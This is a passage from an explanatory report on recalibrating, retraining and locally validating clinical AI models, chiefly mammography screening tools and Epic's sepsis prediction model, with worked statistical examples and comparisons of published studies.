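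Moving the threshold cannot fix a model that ranks cases poorly. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested another commercial product on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine in Switzerland. A single threshold of 23 caught about 90% of cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but 66% on the Philips machine, whose images got much lower scores. Separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised overall sensitivity slightly, from 83.8% to 85.4%. On the Philips machine, sensitivity rose only to 77%, while the human readers had caught 94%. Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may need to be used without the AI.

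Their exact thresholds deserve some caution. The Philips images included only 35 cancers, and the team appears to have chosen and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which makes the results look better than they would on new ones. They also used Youden's index, which, at the cancer rates in their data, counts one missed cancer as equal to about 158 false alarms on the Siemens machine and 244 on the GE machine, although the make of the machine doesn't affect how dangerous a cancer is.

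### User setting or design change?

Manufacturers often let customers adjust the threshold. Transpara, a mammography product, marks a suspicious area when its score exceeds a threshold the user sets in advance (60 by default), according to *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*. Some approvals include evidence for more than one setting. A summary on Innolitics of the FDA file for Annalise's chest X-ray software lists several operating points for detecting fluid around the lungs. At a threshold of 0.2302, the software had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 88.3%, and at 0.2990 its sensitivity was 93.8%. A hospital that switches between these two points still has test results for the setting it uses.

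The opposite view is that the threshold is part of the design because it determines the error rates. The FDA weighs an alert's benefits and risks, which are largely the cases it catches and the false alarms it raises, and both depend on the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* also describes a system in which a device is evaluated at one point in time and expected to stay largely unchanged. For RevealAI-Lung, which gives radiologists a likelihood that a finding is cancer, the Innolitics summary reports that sensitivity rose from 68% to 82% with the tool's help at a threshold of 5%. A hospital could not use that result alone to predict performance at a threshold of 10%.

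Whether the original safety assurance still holds depends on the evidence behind the new threshold. Testing a range of thresholds takes a manufacturer almost no extra work, because it can calculate sensitivity and specificity at all of them from one set of scores and diagnoses. A hospital that chooses a threshold within the published range is using the product as tested, provided its patients and equipment are like those in the test. If it chooses one outside that range, it is making a new claim about error rates and needs its own evidence.

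The mammography studies, however, show a weakness in approving a range of scores. In Grampian, a threshold of 0.4319 after the upgrade gave roughly the same results as 0.2712 had before it. A permitted range of 0.1 to 0.3 would have allowed the setting that recalled almost half of all women and excluded the one that corrected the problem. It would be safer to approve limits on error rates, such as a minimum sensitivity and specificity, and require each site to show that its threshold meets them on its own patients.

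A site that raises its alert threshold will notice the drop in false alarms long before it can count the extra missed cases. Kelly and colleagues could see within two weeks that their AI was recalling too many women, but they had to reset the thresholds using recall rates alone because they did not yet know which women had cancer. Cancers that screening misses may not be found until the next round, three years later.

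## How are models recalibrated and retrained on local data?

Moving a threshold doesn't change patients' scores, so scores that misstate the risk, as EuroSCORE's came to do for heart surgery, stay wrong. A hospital can correct such scores after the model produces them, or it can change the model itself. The smallest correction requires the hospital to estimate one number from its own patients, while the most extensive change may require it to estimate many thousands. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline for researchers, repeats an older rule that nobody should update a model before measuring how well it performs on the new data.

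### Correcting the average risk

Most of these methods work with odds. If a risk is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. In a logistic regression such as the first Epic Sepsis Model, the logit is the total z.

An intercept update adds a constant to every patient's logit:

logit(new risk) = a + logit(old risk)

Adding a constant a to each patient's predicted log-odds multiplies their predicted odds by e^a. The hospital chooses a so that the average predicted risk equals the share of its patients who had the event. It needs scores and outcomes for a sample of patients but not the model's weights, so it can correct a product whose workings the vendor keeps secret.

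Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, give an example in which adding a constant, a, to the model's log odds was enough. Researchers had built a model on 409 men with prostate cancer to predict which cancers were indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. In that group, 20% of the cancers were indolent, compared with 49% among 278 men from a screening programme in Rotterdam, for whom the model's predictions were far too low. The update used an a of 2.58, which multiplies the odds by about 13, and the updated predictions agreed well with the observed outcomes.

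A shortcut requires only one local figure. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, built models that predict whether an infection will resist a given antibiotic. Their web tool lets a hospital enter its own resistance rate and then applies

logit(local risk) = logit(model's risk) − logit(rate in the training data) + logit(local rate)

They tested the formula by training on data from three US medical centres and predicting at a fourth. Where the resistance rates differed by at least three percentage points, the formula improved calibration in four of five cases, and the average gap between predicted and observed rates fell from 6.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The test used the fourth centre's actual rate, whereas a centre using the formula in practice would have to rely on last year's.

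The formula assumes that patients with resistant infections look alike everywhere, as do patients without them, and that only the proportion of each differs. Vergouwe and colleagues give examples where this is false. For the prostate model, the formula would have multiplied the odds by about 4 when they needed multiplying by 13. Another of their models predicted death after a brain injury. In the new group 34% died, compared with 24% in the original, but the new patients were also more severely ill, and the model already accounted for that. The formula would have raised every patient's odds of death by more than 60%, even though the model's average prediction was almost exactly right.

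An intercept update based on real outcomes avoids that mistake, but it always makes the average prediction match the patients used to set it, so that match is not evidence that the model is well calibrated. *External validation and update of the International Medical Prevention Registry* describes such an update to a bleeding-risk score at a Japanese hospital. The ratio of expected to observed bleeds was 1.0 afterward, which the method guarantees. The calibration slope is more informative because it is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too close together. For major bleeding, its confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.45, which is too wide to tell whether the individual risks were right.

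### Logistic recalibration

A model can have the right average and still be too confident, with its high risks too high and its low risks too low. Logistic recalibration corrects for this with a second number, b:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

A b below 1 pulls predictions towards the middle, and a b above 1 spreads them out. The brain-injury model needed a b of 1.25 because its predictions were too close to the middle. The correction in Vergouwe and colleagues changes a predicted 5% risk of death to about 3%, and a predicted 80% to about 87%.

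If b is positive, this correction cannot change the order of the patients. Suppose Anna's old risk is higher than Ben's. Her odds are then also higher, because p/(1 − p) rises whenever p does, and so is the logarithm of her odds. Multiplying both logits by the same positive number keeps hers higher, and so does adding the same constant to both. Converting back to probabilities also preserves the order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same too. (A negative b would reverse the order, and a b of zero would give everyone the same risk.)

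So recalibration cannot help a hospital where the model ranks patients badly. The first Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.54 at one hospital, and any correction of this kind would have left it at 0.54. The proof also assumes that the hospital applies the same correction to every patient. Fitting a separate correction for each ward or scanner may change the order of patients from different wards or scanners.

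The alerts may change even though the ranking stays the same. Suppose a hospital finds that its patients' odds of sepsis are half what the model predicts. Then b is 1 and a is the natural logarithm of ½, or −0.69. A patient whose predicted risk was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, now has odds of 1 to 18, which is a risk of 1/19, or 5.3%.

Suppose the alert threshold stays at 10% after the correction. A corrected risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which corresponds to old odds of 2 to 9, or an old risk of 2/11 (18.2%). Keeping the threshold at 10% therefore has the same effect as raising the old one to 18.2%. Patients who used to score between 10% and 18.2% no longer trigger the alert, so the hospital will miss more cases, or at best the same number.

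Whether that is a mistake depends on why the hospital chose 10%. If its doctors decided that a 10% risk of sepsis justifies a visit to the bedside, they should keep the threshold, because a score of 10% now means a 10% risk. If the hospital chose 10% because the manufacturer had tested the alert there, it should lower the threshold to 5.3%, which alerts staff to the same patients as before.

### Isotonic regression

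Sometimes a model's errors follow no simple pattern. It might be accurate for low-risk patients but overestimate risk for medium-risk patients and underestimate it for high-risk patients. Isotonic regression handles this by fitting a step function. It orders patients by score and finds the steps that best match the observed outcomes, requiring only that a higher score never gets a lower risk.

Patients on the same step get the same risk, so some who were ranked differently are now tied. This can change the AUROC slightly. It also makes thresholds coarser, since a hospital has to alert staff to all the patients on a step or none of them.

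Isotonic regression also needs more data than a formula with two numbers. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, compared the methods on simulated patients, whose true risks are known exactly. Isotonic regression did worst with local samples of both 100 and 500 patients. In the antibiotic study, where Stanford alone supplied almost two million test results, it seemed to work very well, cutting the typical gap between predicted and observed rates for the Stanford models from 32 percentage points to 1.4. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues warn that this figure is optimistic, because they used the same data to choose the correction and to measure it.

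Even the simpler corrections can do harm. In simulations, Ebrahim found that every kind of recalibration worsened the predictions of models built on 500 patients when the local sample had only 100. In one case, where 10% of patients had the event and the local sample therefore contained about ten events, logistic recalibration increased the average distance between predicted and true risk from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. With 500 local patients, recalibration improved models that had been poor to begin with but slightly worsened good ones built on 3,000 patients. The simulated patients seem to have come from the same population as the training data, so there was often little miscalibration to correct. On real data from populations with different event rates, recalibrating on 500 patients corrected most of the miscalibration.

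### Refitting the weights

Correcting the final score cannot fix a model whose inputs predict the outcome differently at the local hospital. If a fast heart rate is a weaker sign of sepsis there, perhaps because the hospital treats many patients with heart disease, the model will overestimate the risk for some patients and underestimate it for others with the same score. The hospital then has to re-estimate the model's weights from its own records, which requires knowing the model's form and having every input and the outcome for each patient.

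A small hospital that refits the whole model will often make it worse through overfitting. It replaces what the original developers learned from their patients with estimates from a few of its own, and some of those estimates reflect chance. When Vergouwe and colleagues refitted the prostate model on all 278 men, the weight for one biopsy grade changed from −0.30 to +0.37, so a grade that doctors read as a sign of aggressive cancer now counted as evidence of a harmless cancer. They estimated that the refitted model would have a calibration slope of 0.86 in new patients, meaning its predictions would be too extreme. When they refitted it on only the first 100 men, the slope was 0.76.

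Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, measured the effect of sample size on updating a score. They built the score on a 2015 survey of US students and applied it to four later surveys. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys. They then updated it with between 250 and 4,000 new answers, repeating each experiment 50 times.

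With 250 answers, of which roughly 25 would report a suicide attempt, refitting lowered the typical AUROC by about 0.04. The intercept update did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions, but it still needed a fair amount of data to be reliable. It met the researchers' standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 answers, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. These surveys differ in time rather than place, but a hospital with few cases of its own has the same problem.

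Shrinkage is a compromise between keeping the old weights and starting again. It pulls each refitted weight part of the way back towards its recalibrated value. Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004) used it in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, and they recommend full refitting only with shrinkage and a relatively large sample.

### Choosing the smallest adequate update

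Vergouwe and colleagues propose a fixed series of tests for deciding how much to change. Each one asks whether the fully refitted model fits the local data better than a simpler alternative by more than chance would explain, given how many extra numbers it estimates. For a model with p weights and an intercept:

1. Compare the refitted model with the original (p + 1 extra numbers). If it is not significantly better, keep the original.
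2. Otherwise, compare it with the intercept update (p extra numbers). If it is not significantly better, update only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with logistic recalibration (p − 1 extra numbers). If it is not significantly better, recalibrate. If it is, refit the weights.

The order matters because running several separate tests would make a hospital more likely to find a difference by chance. In simulations where the original model was correct, the procedure recommended an unnecessary change 5% to 8% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

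For the prostate model, the first test strongly favored the refitted version over the original, and a hospital that used only that test would have refitted all seven weights. The second test showed that nearly all of the improvement came from the intercept (p = 0.40 for the rest), so the procedure led to an intercept update.

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a similar test that also works for models without a simple list of weights, such as random forests. In their simulations, the test usually selected the update suited to the problem: an intercept correction when the outcome had become more or less common, little or no change when only the mix of patients had shifted, and refitting when the links between inputs and outcome had changed.

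With few patients, both procedures tend to select a small change or none, whatever the true problem is. For the brain-injury model, the test selected refitting when run on all 822 patients, but mostly selected recalibration or no change when run on smaller samples of them. Davis and colleagues found the same in US veterans' hospitals, where small samples led to simpler updates than later results justified. If the test selects the original model, a hospital may therefore have a sound model or too little data to tell. With large samples, the test can select refitting even when the benefit is small. For a model that predicts serious infections in feverish children, it selected refitting on 2,019 patients, but this raised the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.77.

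Still, these tests avoid many needless changes, each of which may need a new assessment. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, closed testing led to fewer updates than any fixed schedule. Davis and colleagues later used their test to monitor a kidney injury model for six years. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, they retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, and the updated model stayed better calibrated than the original, which overestimated the risk.

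### Transfer learning and the COVID-19 comparison

Neural networks have too many weights for most hospitals to train one from scratch on their own records. Transfer learning starts from the supplied weights and adjusts them in small steps on local records. If the steps are too large or the local patients differ too much from the original ones, the network can lose what it learned from the original data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transfer learning also requires a copy of the weights, which a vendor may not want to share.

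In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) compared transfer learning with two simpler options at four groups of English hospitals. They trained a small neural network at each group to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs, then tested it at the other three groups in three ways: as supplied, with a new threshold set on local data to catch 85% of cases, and after transfer learning on half of the local training data, again with a local threshold. The table gives average results for the networks brought in from other groups. The first two options have the same AUROC because changing the threshold doesn't change a network's scores.

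| Hospital group | AUROC: supplied scores | AUROC: transfer learning | Sensitivity: as supplied | Sensitivity: local threshold | Sensitivity: transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 71% | 88% | 86% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transfer learning works best and that adapting a model to the site is crucial. Their figures support the second point more strongly than the first. Without adaptation, the networks missed about a third of cases in Portsmouth, against a target of 15%. A new threshold recovered most of the lost sensitivity, and transfer learning added about one percentage point more. Transfer learning also improved the AUROC at every site, by 0.007 to 0.020, which means somewhat fewer false alarms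 for the same sensitivity. The Bedfordshire results are very uncertain because only 29 patients in that test had COVID-19.

The researchers call all the study's methods clinically effective because more than 95.9% of negative results were correct. But only 4.4% of the Birmingham test patients had COVID-19, so a test that called everyone negative would have been right 95.6% of the time. The "as supplied" option also used some local data, because the team rescaled each hospital's measurements using that hospital's own averages. A site could not do this until it had collected data. The team did not report calibration, so the study does not show whether any of these methods gives patients accurate risk estimates.

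### Local or central training?

A hospital with plenty of records might do better to train its own model, or a vendor might pool records from many hospitals and supply one model to all of them. In two large comparisons from 2026, pooling records and tailoring models to individual hospitals both helped less than one might expect.

*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of predicting 12 outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator, using 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems. One is LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The other is a network that learns to predict the next event in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word.

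| Average AUROC | LightGBM | Event-prediction network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the same health system | 0.793 | 0.810 |
| Trained at a different one | 0.715 | 0.785 |
| Trained on all three | 0.795 | 0.816 |

Moving a LightGBM model to another health system lowered its performance by 0.079, a serious loss. The network's performance fell by only 0.025, but the comparison may favor it because the researchers appear to have fitted its last stage, a simple logistic regression, on the receiving hospital's own data. They did not do this for the LightGBM models. Training on all three systems was barely better than training on local data alone. Models from elsewhere were most useful to hospitals with few records, and locally trained networks generally caught up after about 3,000 patients.

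Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also found that models trained at one hospital performed unevenly at others. The AUROC of Stanford's model for vancomycin resistance in urine infections fell from 0.838 to 0.738 in North Carolina. They then trained models on data from all four centres, with and without the patient's hospital as an input. The AUROC typically differed by less than 0.001, so a single set of weights ranked patients about as well without that input. This result applies only to hospitals that contributed training data.

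An earlier study of COVID-19 deaths in Brazil, *Improving the performance of machine learning algorithms for health outcomes predictions*, supports local training more clearly. Training on a hospital's own data gave the best results at 11 of 18 hospitals, even though the hospitals averaged only about 470 patients each. The study compared eight training strategies on small test groups, so chance probably determined which strategy performed best at some hospitals.

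These results suggest that a hospital with a few hundred cases should usually keep the central model's weights and correct its scores. Refitting makes sense when a local test shows that the model ranks patients badly and the hospital has several thousand records to train on. All of this depends on the local records being right about who had the condition.

### What survives of the original assurance

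At the invented hospital, the safety argument depended on the alert using the tested parameters, firing at the tested score, and giving scores that match the real risk. Each method of recalibration or retraining affects these premises differently.

| Method | Tested weights | Tested ranking | Tested sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept update | Kept | Kept | Kept if the threshold is converted too |
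| Logistic recalibration | Kept | Kept if b is positive | Kept if the threshold is converted too |
| Isotonic regression | Kept | Kept, apart from new ties | Roughly kept if a step ends near the old threshold |
| Refitting | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Transfer learning | Lost | Lost | Lost |

"Kept" means only that the central results are as relevant to the hospital as they were before the change. A model that already ranked local patients badly will continue to rank them badly.

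The three corrections to the score can also strengthen the argument. The premise that a score of 20 means a 20% risk may have been false at this hospital from the first day, and recalibration is the way to make it true. The hospital needs local evidence that the recalibration worked, but a fairly modest amount can be enough because it is testing one or two new numbers rather than a new model.

Refitting and transfer learning preserve only the parts of the safety argument that do not depend on the model's weights, such as the list of inputs and the intended use. Epic chose refitting for the second version of its sepsis model.

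## What happened when the sepsis model was retrained at each hospital?

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from November 2022, uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, and assigns a value to each resulting group. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the score comes from the sum of their values. Version 1 gave each input the same weight in every patient, whereas trees can make a fast heart rate count for more when blood pressure is also low.

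Epic developed version 2 of its sepsis model on records from three health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 66 inputs, chosen from 900 candidates. A hospital can run this "global" version as supplied or retrain it. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use.

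*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic fixed the model's architecture, inputs and hyperparameters (settings that control training, such as the number of trees). The Mass General Brigham health system matched each input to a field in its own records and trained the model on its own past patients.

Epic also changed what the model predicts. Version 2 was trained using the Sepsis-3 definition, which the Houston study of version 1 used. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic said Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed its first model. The definition depends on orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treats for infection cannot count as septic.

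Hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. By Epic's count, 125 healthcare organisations used version 1 in May 2025 and 78 used version 2. In August 2025, version 2 was live at 95 organisations, which run 731 hospitals, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Four health systems and four models

Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Each system had retrained version 2 of the sepsis model on its own patients and then used it for live alerts. Version 1 kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. They excluded scores generated after a patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria.

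| | Michigan | Oregon (OHSU) | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Median stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic encounters excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

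These results are close to or better than Epic's own. Wong and colleagues report that Epic's AUROC for version 2 was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, a range they learned in a Microsoft Teams meeting with the company. Outside tests of version 1 had fallen well short of Epic's figures, so hospitals can now rely more on what the vendor reports.

The same score threshold does not catch the same share of sepsis cases at every hospital. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues. At Michigan, that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, because catching 60% required lowering it to 14. At the other three health systems, it would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alarms than the table implies.

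The last row of the table makes the sensitivity less impressive. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if the result of a complete blood count is not yet available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and left out patients who became septic in that first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of septic encounters, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all septic patients. The equivalent figures are 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory. Clinicians may not need a model to identify patients who arrive already septic, but hospital staff might not realise that "60% sensitivity" excludes them.

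Wong and colleagues offer two main explanations for the differences in AUROC. The model seems better at detecting sepsis that begins before or soon after arrival, and Emory and MetroHealth had more of these cases. The two weaker results also each came from a single large referral hospital, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all encounters lasted only about five hours, so patients with minor complaints may also have raised the AUROC, as they may have done for Sepsis Watch. Four health systems are too few to separate these explanations from each other, or from differences in how well each system's retraining worked.

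### Better than version 1, but for which reason?

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same encounters, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity was 7% to 14%. The AUROC gap between the best and worst sites shrank from 0.19 with version 1 to 0.10 with version 2. Currey and Tarabichi (2025), who were also on the four-system team, had earlier found an AUROC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1 across 35,076 emergency visits at a safety-net hospital. That hospital was probably MetroHealth, so the two studies may not be independent.

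This comparison cannot show how much local retraining helped, because Epic changed other things at the same time. Version 2 uses decision trees instead of a weighted sum, takes different inputs, and was trained on a different definition of sepsis. The researchers tested both versions against that new definition, Sepsis-3, which favours version 2.

Live alerts may also have made version 2 look better, as in Houston, by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, since sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and all four systems had already been using alerts from version 1. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

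Version 2's performance also fell much less than version 1's when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician suspected sepsis, meaning before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Its AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the earlier Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, version 1's AUROC had dropped to 0.47 in a similar test. When version 2 correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinician's first order, depending on the site.

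### One model and three definitions of sepsis

Mass General Brigham tested its retrained model before deciding whether to use it. Its nine hospitals range from large academic centres to small rural ones, and it trained one model for all of them on about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023. It then ran the model on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, so the alerts could not influence who counted as septic.

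The team applied three sepsis definitions to the same scores: Sepsis-3; SEP-1, the basis of federal quality reporting; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC designed for surveillance. The table gives PPVs at thresholds chosen by a version of Youden's rule.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
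| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, even though it had not been trained on that definition. Timing may partly explain this. The three definitions place the onset of sepsis at different moments, and the team used each patient's highest score before onset. A later onset gives the model more test results and more chances to produce a high score. The AUROCs were higher for definitions with later onset, but three definitions are too few to show that timing is the reason.

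A hospital can change its model's measured AUROC by almost 0.1 by using a different definition of sepsis, even with the same model and patients. That is as large as the difference between the best and worst of the four health systems. An assurance case that cites an AUROC for sepsis prediction therefore needs to specify the definition, and a hospital that compares its own result with the vendor's needs to use the same one.

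The mix of patients mattered even more. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with the headline figure of 0.89. At the threshold the team reports for this group, 36% of patients would have set off an alert, and about one alert in five would have been correct. A ward nurse would see results closer to these than to the headline figure.

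The retrained model otherwise performed consistently. Its AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the smallest ones. The smallest hospitals could hardly have trained a model alone, because only 102 of their patients had sepsis during the study. The team also found no decline in performance over the study period, though the test began nearly ten months after the training data ended. But the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at the highest scores.

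### Removing scores from after a lactate order

The Mass General Brigham team also checked whether the model relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, excluding scores from after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC, but excluding scores from after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. The team still reports "no significant degradation" before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

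One possible explanation is label leakage, which Kamran and colleagues suspected in version 1. The retrained model may be relying on the lactate order or its result.

The AUROC may instead have fallen because the analysis left out everyone who never had a lactate order. In the same test, the team found that the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many alerts are correct, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Taking information away from a model should not make its alerts more accurate, but leaving out those patients would raise this measure by making sepsis more common among the patients tested. The remaining patients without sepsis would also be sicker on average and harder to tell apart from those with it, so the AUROC would fall even if the model made no use of lactate.

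In the four-system study, moving the cut-off to the lactate order reduced the AUROC by at most 0.02, which supports this second explanation. Lactate orders may still raise the model's AUROC, but probably by much less than 0.14.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

Tuttle and colleagues tested the global version of the model, without retraining it locally, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in and around Boston. The model ran silently from August to October 2024, covering 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The team analysed the same scores in two ways and got very different results.

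In the first analysis, the team counted each stay once. For septic patients, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else they used the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of septic patients, typically two hours ahead, with about six false alerts for each correct one.

In the second analysis, for every hour of a stay, the team took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. The AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each correct one.

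Suppose a patient scores above 25 on arrival, the next morning, and on the third day, two hours before sepsis begins. The nurse has to respond to all three alerts. Counting by prediction gives one correct alert and at least two false ones, because sepsis does not begin within eight hours of the first two. Counting by patient records only a success, because it ignores the early false alarms of everyone who later develops sepsis.

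Length of stay adds to the difference. Half of the Tufts patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that counting by patient tends to make a model look better than it is.

That is not always true. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues applied a different sepsis model to 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin (*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*). The AUROC was about the same whether they used each patient's peak score or every hourly score (0.67 for the latter). Patients without sepsis had longer records than the septic patients had before onset, so they had more chances to reach a high score by luck, which made the model look worse. When the researchers cut those records to comparable lengths, the peak-score AUROC rose by 0.08. The bias can go in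 either direction, depending on which group is monitored for longer.

Which way of counting is more useful depends on how the hospital uses the score. The result by patient matters more to a hospital that uses the score to put patients on a watch list, once per stay. If the software interrupts a nurse each time the score is high, the result by prediction is closer to what the nurse experiences.

### Muting the alerts

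Many hospitals mute repeat alerts so that staff do not get the same warning every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

If a patient becomes septic 11 hours after arrival, an alert at hour 2 counts as false because it came nine hours early. The software then mutes further alerts until hour 10. For most of that time, sepsis is less than eight hours away, so the silence counts as a series of misses. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off early alerts like this one, so muting hides many scores that would have counted as correct.

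Whether muting left the patient worse off depends on how the nurse responded to the alert at hour two. If she dismissed it, muting removed her next warnings. If she watched the patient more closely, she lost nothing from the muting, and the 0.53 understates how well the muted system worked.

Muting reduces the workload. In Berlin, muting for four hours cut alarms for patients without sepsis from 0.55 to 0.14 an hour, but it cut alarms for septic patients by about the same proportion. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining alerts were not much more likely to be correct. Muting is a local setting, like the threshold, and a vendor's test of the model's scores does not cover it.

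### Did the retraining help?

In a statement to TechTarget, Epic said that version 2's "built-in localization capabilities" address the differences between sites, and it cited the four-system study as independent validation. But that study found large differences between sites after retraining, and it recommends that every hospital validate the model locally. It could not assess how the model performs without retraining, because all four systems had retrained it.

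At Tufts, the global version had an AUROC of 0.86 when counted by patient, which is in the middle of the results for the five retrained models (0.82 to 0.92). Its specificity at about 60% sensitivity was 88%, the same as in Oregon and higher than at Michigan. These figures alone give no sign that retraining made any difference.

When each prediction is scored separately, the retrained models appear far better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 at the four systems (predicting 12 hours ahead) and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham (eight hours ahead), compared with 0.62 at Tufts. Much of this gap may come from how the AUROCs were calculated. Tuttle and colleagues calculated one for each hour since admission and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others who had been in hospital equally long. The other teams seem to have pooled scores from all hours. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis began in the first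 12 hours, and high scores were also most common soon after arrival. In a pooled analysis, this pattern raises a model's AUROC even if the model cannot tell which new arrivals will become septic.

Retraining shows no clear advantage in the number of alerts per case either. At the four systems, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 high scores to find one patient who became septic within 12 hours. At Tufts, the figure was about 25 for sepsis within eight hours.

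Comparing different hospitals cannot show whether retraining improved the model. Tufts used a shorter organ failure score to define sepsis than the four systems did, and its patients were different. Age alone can have a large effect. The global version's AUROC at Tufts was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. A retrained model at a hospital with many older patients could easily do worse than an untuned one at a hospital with younger patients, even if retraining had improved it.

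To measure the effect of retraining, a hospital would need to score the same patients with both the global and retrained versions, using records not used in training. None of these studies did so, although the four systems showed that a hospital can run a second model in the background. If the global version would have worked just as well, a hospital that retrained it has to prove a new model safe without any added benefit to its patients.

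## How can local data mislead an update?

The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues retrained Epic's sepsis model on past patients, some of whom may have been in hospital while the first version's alerts were running. Those patients' records would show what happened after doctors had seen a warning. Retraining on such records can make a model worse, even if every entry is correct.

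### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Suppose a hospital uses an alert for septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during sepsis. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 have the same warning signs, and the model gives each of them a 30% risk. That estimate is accurate, because 30 of them would go into shock if nobody saw the score.

1. The alert fires for all 100 patients.
2. Because of the alert, doctors give early treatment to 60 patients who would not otherwise have received it. This prevents nine cases of shock.
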